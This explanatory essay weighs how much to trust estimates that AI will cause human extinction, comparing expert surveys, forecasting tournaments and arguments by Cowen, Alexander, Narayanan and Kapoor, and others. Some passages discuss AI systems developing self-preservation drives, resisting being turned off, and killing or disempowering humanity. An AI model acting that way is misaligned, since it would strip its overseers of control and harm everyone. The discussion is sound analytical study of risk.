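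Even a little trust in other people's judgement makes a large difference to anyone who is nearly certain. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% but admits a one-in-ten chance that she should be using Hubinger's judgement instead of her own. If we treat his figure as exactly 10%, she should move to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. A believer at 99% who admits a one-in-ten chance that he should be using the judgement of someone at 2% comes down to about 89%. Each now gives roughly ten times the probability to the outcome they had nearly ruled out. The believer would probably keep campaigning for the same treaty at 89%, but the sceptic now puts the risk at eleven times the level she had been prepared to ignore.

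## Whose opinion on AI catastrophe should count, and how good have the forecasts been?

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI catastrophe herself can rely on another person's judgement, but her estimate of the risk can differ more than fiftyfold depending on whom she chooses.

Many people look first to AI researchers. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large figures. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Giving the median alone as the researchers'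 view is therefore badly misleading, because their answers varied so widely.

Those answers are three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. But that is a view about policy, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could easily hold it.

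People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events over short periods, give much lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants tried to forecast accurately and persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Seven participants answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

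The public knows the views of staff at the leading laboratories mostly through those who chose to speak. Hubinger and Marks did so in September 2026, and Axios noted that only days earlier Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. These statements don't show how many calmer colleagues saw no reason to post. An anonymous company-wide poll run by an outsider would be a much better test of Coxon's claim about what the builders of AI believe.

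The same institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

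| Group | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Safety and existential-risk leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
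| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

### What the surveys measure

Some of these differences arise because the questions covered different outcomes. Disempowerment is a broader category than extinction, since people could survive but permanently lose control of their future. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people is also much easier to bring about than one that kills everybody.

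The wording of a question can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers asked the general public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another. People who have never had to think about tiny probabilities may not have a settled estimate.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used open-ended questions and found that researchers worried mainly about more immediate social problems. This is consistent with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher can give that estimate and still mention misinformation first when asked what worries her.

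Survey results also depend on who answers. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

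The 2023 survey may have a milder form of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But the organisers could compare response rates only by characteristics they knew in advance, and they didn't know how worried the non-respondents were.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers are close together, but they are not independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including earlier surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Averaging their answers with the researchers' would therefore count many of the same opinions twice.

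### Why experts disagree

Field (2025) tried to explain the spread in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with experience or publications in AI. He had emailed 1,090, mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so only about one in ten replied. They rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Field had based the statements on objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

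The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two camps disagree about what goals AI systems will have and whether anyone will be able to stop them, which are two of the four steps in the usual case for doom.

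They also differ in what they know. About 63% of the respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, many AI researchers are not the epistemic peers of safety researchers on this question, and listeners have a reason to give their opinions less weight.

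But the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A few very worried safety researchers who know the vocabulary could produce much of that correlation by themselves. Field's sample included about ten at most, and most of them came through the same fellowship that supported his study. Knowing the term is also different from knowing the idea, since 51% of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, although far fewer knew the name of the theory that predicts them.

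The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about practical machine learning. That could make them worse judges of how soon anyone will build superhuman AI, or of what training does to a system's goals.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A single short passage is a weak test, but this was the only part of the survey where chance, rather than respondents' own interests, determined what they learned.

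An earlier project was a much stronger test of the theory that sceptics are unaware of the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed widely. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain why Thorstad rejects much of the case for instrumental convergence either.

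### People who study what they fear

Even a strong link between knowledge and worry wouldn't show that the worried people are right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young researchers, 100 are worried about AI. Half of them go into safety research, and so do ten of the other 900. The new field has 60 members, and 50 of them (83%) were worried before they had done any research. Once they have learned the field's vocabulary, a survey would find that the people who know most about AI safety are the most worried, whether AI is dangerous or harmless.

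AI companies may select in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks that building AI will kill everyone has a reason to turn down the job, or to resign as Coxon did, so the people who stay may be calmer than the evidence warrants. (Some worried people do join, hoping to make the technology safer.)

A listener would like to know how people's minds change once they start studying the problem. If many of the ten unworried recruits became frightened and hardly any of the fifty worried ones relaxed, their research would probably have taught them something alarming. Researchers could find this out by surveying the same people over several years, but not by surveying everybody once.

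### How the tournament forecasts turned out

Another way to choose among experts is to see who has predicted well. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to four results that came about:

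| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and domain experts gave them 24.6%. All four happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent results. A listener who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts on questions like these by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Treating the results as independent, by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each one and multiplying the four ratios, would give about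 65 to 1, which is far too strong.

The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts did worse. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expect more of new technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

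Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports Lewis's advice to average.

AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters. In August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). On November 20, 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics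 endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

An event given a 10% chance will sometimes happen, even when the forecasters are well calibrated. Some panellists had also given low probabilities because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which has nothing to do with what AI can do. But in spring 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

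Not every group has been too cautious. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that a crowd of forecasters had been about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but had underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### From test scores to extinction

The tournament's data give little support to the inference that superforecasters' 0.38% estimate must be far too low because they were wrong about AI in 2022. When the institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, it found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

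This also undermines the opposite argument, that the public should trust the superforecasters' low estimate because of their outstanding record. That record is for questions that resolve within a few years, and on those questions people who feared AI were about as accurate as people who didn't. The comparison is weak evidence either way, since many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons.

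Progress in AI bears directly on only part of the case for extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached her 0.38% by giving a 20% chance to somebody building superhuman AI by 2100, and a 1.9% chance to extinction if they do. If the last few years persuade her to raise the chance of the first step to 60%, her estimate triples to 1.14%. Even if she became certain that superhuman AI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 1.9%. To go higher, she would need evidence about the later steps, such as AISI's findings about Mythos 5.

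People can also agree about the near future and still disagree about what follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take decades, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Next year's scores won't settle his argument with someone who expects the same scores but considers benchmarks a better guide.

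Superforecasters have responded to their misses. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, they had over nine months raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They also now thought an AI system would match top professionals at most non-physical work slightly sooner than the experts expected. Their 0.38% estimate predates these changes, so anyone who defers to superforecasters should be wary of quoting it as their current opinion.

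### A person who deferred and ended up not knowing

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a LessWrong forum post by a doctoral student who studies how to estimate these risks, describes an attempt to take deference to other people's views seriously. The student knew that many people who had thought about AI for longer, and were at least as clever, disagreed with one another. The student's own view also kept changing with whatever they had just read.

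So the student tried to identify the real experts, but had reasons to doubt both groups. Safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them further. Other AI researchers often dismissed arguments that they plainly hadn't considered. The student concluded, "I really don't know". They put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at 5% to 95%, and the chance of a permanent catastrophe if it arrives at 0.1% to 95%.

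Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.005%, and multiplying the two high ones gives about 90%. That range is an honest description of confusion, but anyone making a decision needs a narrower estimate, and the result depends heavily on the method used. The midpoint of the range is 45%, while the geometric mean of the odds at its two ends is about 2%. Someone who says "I don't know" may therefore be relying on a very alarming estimate or a fairly calm one.

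The student's rules for changing their mind are more useful than the range. They would give a lot of weight to a clear expert who had carefully considered the other side, especially one who disagreed with close colleagues, and very little to another member of Yudkowsky's institute who agreed with him. They also looked for points that experts conceded to their opponents. Many sceptics granted much of what the worried side said, which largely explains why the student's upper limits were so high. A concession is good evidence because the person making it has no motive to exaggerate. It can also address a single step of the argument, whereas an overall probability combines all the steps.

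One reader replied that the experts didn't describe each other's positions accurately, and should have to find exactly where they disagreed before anyone tried to average their views. The student agreed that this would help but pointed out that people have to make decisions in the meantime.

### What a modest reader could believe

Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the AI researchers' 5%, the safety leaders' 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, ignoring differences between the questions they were asked. The simple average is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 4%. If she trusts one group much more than the others, she could end up anywhere from about 0.5% to 25%. These figures are rough, but she would be unlikely to get far outside that range by deference alone.

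Near-certainty of doom is well outside the range of what most informed people believe. A reader who starts at 10% and averages in the view of someone at 99% would have to give that person more than 95% of the weight to reach 95% herself. Yudkowsky may have reasons that justify such confidence, but the opinions of informed people in general don't support it.

Near-zero is at least as hard to reach. If the reader's favourite sceptic says the risk is exactly zero, and everyone else averages 10%, she has to give the sceptic 99% of the weight to get down to 0.1%. (Geometric averaging behaves very differently here, because a single zero drags the result to zero however many people disagree. Somebody who uses it has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers first, and her answer may depend heavily on which ones she picks.)

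The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A modest reader who expects slow progress could therefore come close to Hamiel's view of extinction in the next few years, but could not take the same view of the whole century. Hubinger's estimate looks high by the same standard. He gave more than 10% for extinction by 2036, while the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave 5% by 2050 for a much less severe catastrophe. To keep his figure, he has to say what he knows that the panel doesn't. He may well have an answer, since the panel finished its forecasts on June 10, before the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's test of Mythos 5.

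## If nobody can predict the future, is the risk smaller?

Expert panels have misjudged how much AI would improve over two or three years, so it is fair to doubt that anyone can say what it will do by 2100. Some people treat that doubt as a reason to worry less. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for this view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023).

Cowen argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to, which he says included the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody at the start of the fossil-fuel era predicted its effects much better. He thinks people can predict the short-term results of a radical technology, if imperfectly, but that nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term: "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman, and not your next-door neighbor."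 He concludes that the correct attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.

His best point is that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, whether or not the danger is real. Destruction is easier than creation, and it is also easier to describe, because picturing how everything ends is much easier than picturing how billions of people would adapt and keep things working. Suppose these people would come up with a persuasive story of destruction 90% of the time for a technology that really is deadly, and 60% of the time for a harmless one. The story has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it should raise someone's estimate that the technology is deadly from 10% to about 14%.

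This is a good reason to discount stories such as the one about Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is a weaker reason to discount test results like those for Mythos 5, which are observations rather than stories. It also doesn't show that there is a persuasive case for extinction from every new technology; few of the people who built railways, for example, thought that railways might kill everyone.

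Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", and thinks it could prolong American power and help with other existential risks. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, he can't foresee these benefits either. But some broad results are easier to predict than the details. A printer in 1450 could have predicted cheaper books, though not the Wars of Religion. Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether extinction is more like the cheaper books or the wars, and we can't settle that from the history of printing.

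The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) has Cowen asking the worriers for a more convincing case. That is a reasonable request, but it sits awkwardly with radical agnosticism, because if no one can foresee such futures then no case about them could convince him. (He does support work on alignment and has funded some of it.)

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander thinks people long made the same mistake about timing by assuming that AI must be far off because nobody knew when it would arrive.

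He asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone.

A long list of things the aliens might do is not evidence that we are safe. They might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. If someone lists a hundred possibilities, treats them as equally likely, and includes only one in which the aliens kill us all, the risk seems to be 1%. A more imaginative person could list two hundred and get 0.5% without having learned anything about the aliens.

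The method fails because the items on such a list are neither equally likely nor equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers many possible futures, as does "The aliens kill us all", since they could do it out of fear, for our planet or by accident. Alexander's sillier suggestion, that their religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, covers very few. Any detailed story of how AI kills everyone is improbable, as Cowen says, but so is any detailed story of how we survive. A hundred separate ways for AI to kill us, each with a probability of 0.3%, would add up to 30%.

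### Rival reference classes

A more promising defence of Cowen starts from the fact that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone. Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that they use to estimate how often something like the present case happens. Alexander shows how easily two people can choose different ones. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one in our own ancestry, and each time the older species disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. (The second count is looser than it looks, because some of those species may have evolved into their successors rather than losing out to them.)

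Users of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis", and it can go on for a long time. *Memetic Judo #1*, another post from the same circle, points to the growing damage weapons can do. Readers of *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* suggested civilisations and species in general as further reference classes.

| Reference class | What has happened so far | Risk it suggests |
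|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | None has killed everyone | Near zero |
| More intelligent successors in our ancestry | The older species disappeared | Near 100% |
| Species in general | Almost all have gone extinct | High in the end, tiny in any one decade |
| Weapons, from clubs to nuclear arsenals | The area one can destroy keeps growing | Rising |

People choosing among these reference classes must decide which similarities matter. AI resembles earlier inventions if it remains a tool that people use, and a successor species if it pursues its own goals. Field's respondents were already divided between these two views of AI, so choosing a reference class mostly restates their disagreement.

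Someone who can't decide which reference class AI belongs to can average the risk from each, weighted by how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. Even the class of past inventions doesn't imply zero risk. The rule that gives a coin of unknown bias a 2/3 chance of heads after one head would give the next invention a 1 in 102 chance of causing extinction, or about 1%, after a hundred that didn't. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and puts the risk at 1% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. Her estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 5%. She has stated her inputs, though all of them are debatable.

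### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander advises saying 50% when we are totally uncertain, as with the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?" He says anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on something other than ignorance, and needs to give an argument for it.

Giving every possibility the same probability works for a single meaningless question, but it fails as a general rule because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the two possibilities are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, survival without control of our future, a world much like today's and a far better one, extinction gets 25%. Alexander rejects dividing the future into a hundred equally likely parts, but dividing it into two is no better justified.

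The rule can also contradict common sense. Suppose someone gives 50% to "AI kills everyone by 2036" because she knows nothing about it, and 50% to "AI kills everyone by 2100" for the same reason. The second claim is true whenever the first is, so she can consistently give both the same probability only if she sees no chance that AI kills everyone between 2036 and 2100, and she can't rule that out if she knows nothing.

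Alexander doesn't follow the rule himself. After thinking about the question a lot, he puts the risk at 33%. He used the 50% to show, correctly, that Cowen can't justify a low number by ignorance alone. But ignorance alone can't justify a high number either, so "we can't know" is as good a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's 99.5% as it is to distrust one in a million.

### Numbers too poor for policy

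Philip Ball complained about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). It seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air", and he was dismayed that no one was curious about how Hubinger had arrived at it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already turned this sort of complaint into a careful argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

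- counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents
- reasoning from a trustworthy theory, which helps with asteroids because physics links the size of an impact to how often it happens
- relying on a forecaster's judgement, backed by a good record

They argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither suitable past cases nor such a theory, and so can only offer "feelings dressed up as numbers".

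They don't think a good forecasting record would help either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other had the better logarithmic score. Someone with a superb record could therefore say 1% when the true probability is one in a million without anyone noticing.

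That calculation assumes events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A test using only long shots would reveal the cautious forecaster's overestimates much sooner. If she gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand events whose true probability was one in a million, she would expect about ten to happen and would almost certainly see none. But nobody has a thousand long shots that resemble extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds for this question.

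Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, but they don't think governments should restrict people's freedom on the basis of such forecasts. They argue that a liberal state has to be able to justify its restrictions, and that a guess isn't a justification. They prefer policies that do some good whatever the risk turns out to be, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

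One reader asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same poorly understood subject. They answer part of this objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But that principle is about who has to justify a policy, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk was 20%.

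Governments also can't avoid deciding whether to act on AI risk by waiting for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who manage risks routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A government that leaves AI alone because the estimates are poor is treating the risk as too small to justify acting, and poor estimates don't support that conclusion either.

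### When the argument itself may be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a good model of the risk could be mistaken, and that no model can measure the chance of its own failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had worked out what this does to an estimate. They were interested in the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argued, it has given only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the argument being sound:

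P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

Flaws like this are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked how one form of lithium would behave, so the explosion was fifteen megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

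Physicists had also made a mistake in the safety case for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State. They relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers pointed out that anyone able to check must live on a planet that survived, even in a universe where most planets don't. Correcting for this lowered the estimated risk. A flaw in a reassuring argument means that the argument can't support such a tiny number, but it doesn't mean that there is danger.

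According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning had a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken, and a mistake meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹² whether the original figure was 10⁻⁴⁰ or zero.

The formula applies to alarming arguments as well. Suppose a reader meets an argument that, if sound, makes extinction from AI 95% likely. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is sound, and her fallback estimate without it is 5%. Her estimate should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%. Another reader has the same fallback but meets a reassuring argument that, if sound, makes the risk 0.1%, and he is 90% sure that it is sound. His estimate should be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%, which is nearly six times the argument's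 figure, even though he trusts his argument much more than she trusts hers.

Doubt has pulled both of them towards 5%, so the choice of fallback matters a great deal. The writer of the forum post on ridicule estimated that extinction was about 99% likely if Yudkowsky's model of AI was right, but he gave the model only a 20% chance of being right. He still ended up at 60%, because he thought there was a 40% chance that the model was wrong and AI would kill us for some other reason. That amounts to a fallback of 50%, the chance of extinction if the model is wrong. With the same doubts and a fallback of 5%, he would have ended up at 24%.

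A commenter argued for a high fallback because, if Yudkowsky is wrong about how intelligence works, the surprise will probably make alignment harder. But the fallback is supposed to be what one would believe if Yudkowsky's argument failed, so it can't depend too much on his view of how hard the problem is. Someone who bases her fallback on the record of earlier inventions has to be careful in the same way, because that record helps only if AI is like those inventions.

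Using several independent arguments reduces this dependence, because all of them would have to fail before anyone needed the fallback. Ord and colleagues praise a layered safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes the collider made would quickly decay. If that was wrong, a second argument made it unlikely that the holes could be both stable and dangerous. If that was wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that such holes would either grow too slowly to matter or not exist.

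### Multiplying the steps

Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% rests on layers of this kind. He asks what could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and how likely each safeguard is to fail if the others have failed as well:

| What has to happen | His probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Further work on alignment fails too | 30% |
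| No earlier disaster leads to a ban | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

These multiply to 2.6%. (He describes the chance of a ban as around a coin flip, but his total implies 40% for the fourth step.) He also uses the method to argue against near-certainty. Someone who thinks each of five steps is 90% likely should give all five together a probability of only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

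One reader objected that a person who is wrong about one of these steps is likely to be wrong about the others. For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy, and each of five safeguards has a 90% chance of failing if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The chance that all five fail is about 30%, because they tend to fail together if alignment is hard. Each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those chances as if they were independent would give only about 3%.

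Multiplying the probabilities is still correct, as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. In the example, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Once it has failed, we are probably in the hard case, so the second has an 82% chance of failing, and the later ones get close to 90%. Bentham's Bulldog says that he took account of this, so the objection is to his numbers. If ordinary training had failed to align a superintelligence, that would be a bad sign for other methods too, but he gives them the same 30% chance of failing. Raising the third and fourth steps to 60% would triple his total to about 8%.

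Long lists of steps also tend to push estimates down. People hesitate to say 95% about anything controversial, and lowering the probability of every step a little has a large combined effect. Five steps at 95% give 77%, while five at 80% give 33%. Anyone who splits the five steps into ten and keeps using 80% gets 11%, although the danger hasn't changed. A list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. A pessimist could use the same method to make the risk look larger, by listing what has to go right. If our survival requires each of twenty powerful systems to be safe, and each is 95% likely to be, we have only a 36% chance. That figure is too low because systems that companies build in similar ways will tend to be safe or unsafe together, and Bentham's Bulldog's figure may be too low for a similar reason.

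In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He emphasises that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and warns that averages mislead when the steps leading to catastrophe are so uncertain. But a person who doesn't know which world she lives in has to average over them. If there is a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 40%, she most likely lives in the safer world, but she should still put the probability of catastrophe at about 13%.

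### "It sounds like science fiction"

Many people dismiss the danger because it sounds absurd to them, without multiplying any probabilities. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) described Yudkowsky and Soares's book as partly "third-rate sci-fi", though its reviewer also found Yudkowsky harder to ignore than most doomsayers. The forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to find out whether this reaction contains any good reasoning. Its writer finds the case for danger at least as strong, but thinks the reaction deserves serious study.

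Part of the reaction is a sense that human life goes on. The total value of what people consume has tended to rise for 12,000 years, despite plagues and wars, and extinction would end that trend. Readers of the post found two problems with this argument. First, the curve that best fits the trend rises ever faster until 2047, when it breaks down and gives no further predictions, so it is hardly a forecast of business as usual. Second, the trend concerns goods that somebody makes on purpose, and machines could continue making them without us.

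We can be right to distrust ideas from science fiction even if novelists are no worse than anyone else at choosing ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are good, and fiction has featured a fifth of the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones. We hear about all the good ideas, because experts discuss them, but we hear about a bad idea only if it makes an exciting story. We therefore know 200 ideas from fiction, of which only 20 (10%) are good, and 80 other ideas, all of them good.

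This distrust makes sense when we know an idea only from films. But many experts now discuss extinction from AI, so we would have heard of it without the films, and its appearance in them is very little evidence for or against it. One reader noted that fiction has a mixed record, since it depicted jetpacks, which proved impractical, as well as tablet computers, which people now use.

Several readers said that such rules of thumb work best for deciding whether a subject is worth looking into, and that someone who has studied the arguments should rely mostly on those arguments. The writer answered that they were overrating arguments. He thought Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse were probably strong and intuitive too, yet capitalism has not collapsed. His warning is fair, and the formula of Ord and colleagues can account for it in the probability that an argument is sound. Someone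 who lowers that probability because clever arguments often fail, and then lowers the final estimate again because the conclusion sounds ridiculous, is counting the same doubt twice.

### Prophets who were wrong

Capitalism's collapse is one of many predicted disasters that didn't happen. *the doomers were right*, by the blogger algon33, describes people arguing that the world has thrived despite alarmists' warnings that television would destroy reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order and books would ruin people's memories. LeCun has compared fears about AI to the old fears about coffee. At around twenty, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010 and probably wipe us out. Ball adds that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong. He equally distrusts their warnings and their promises, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind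 that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

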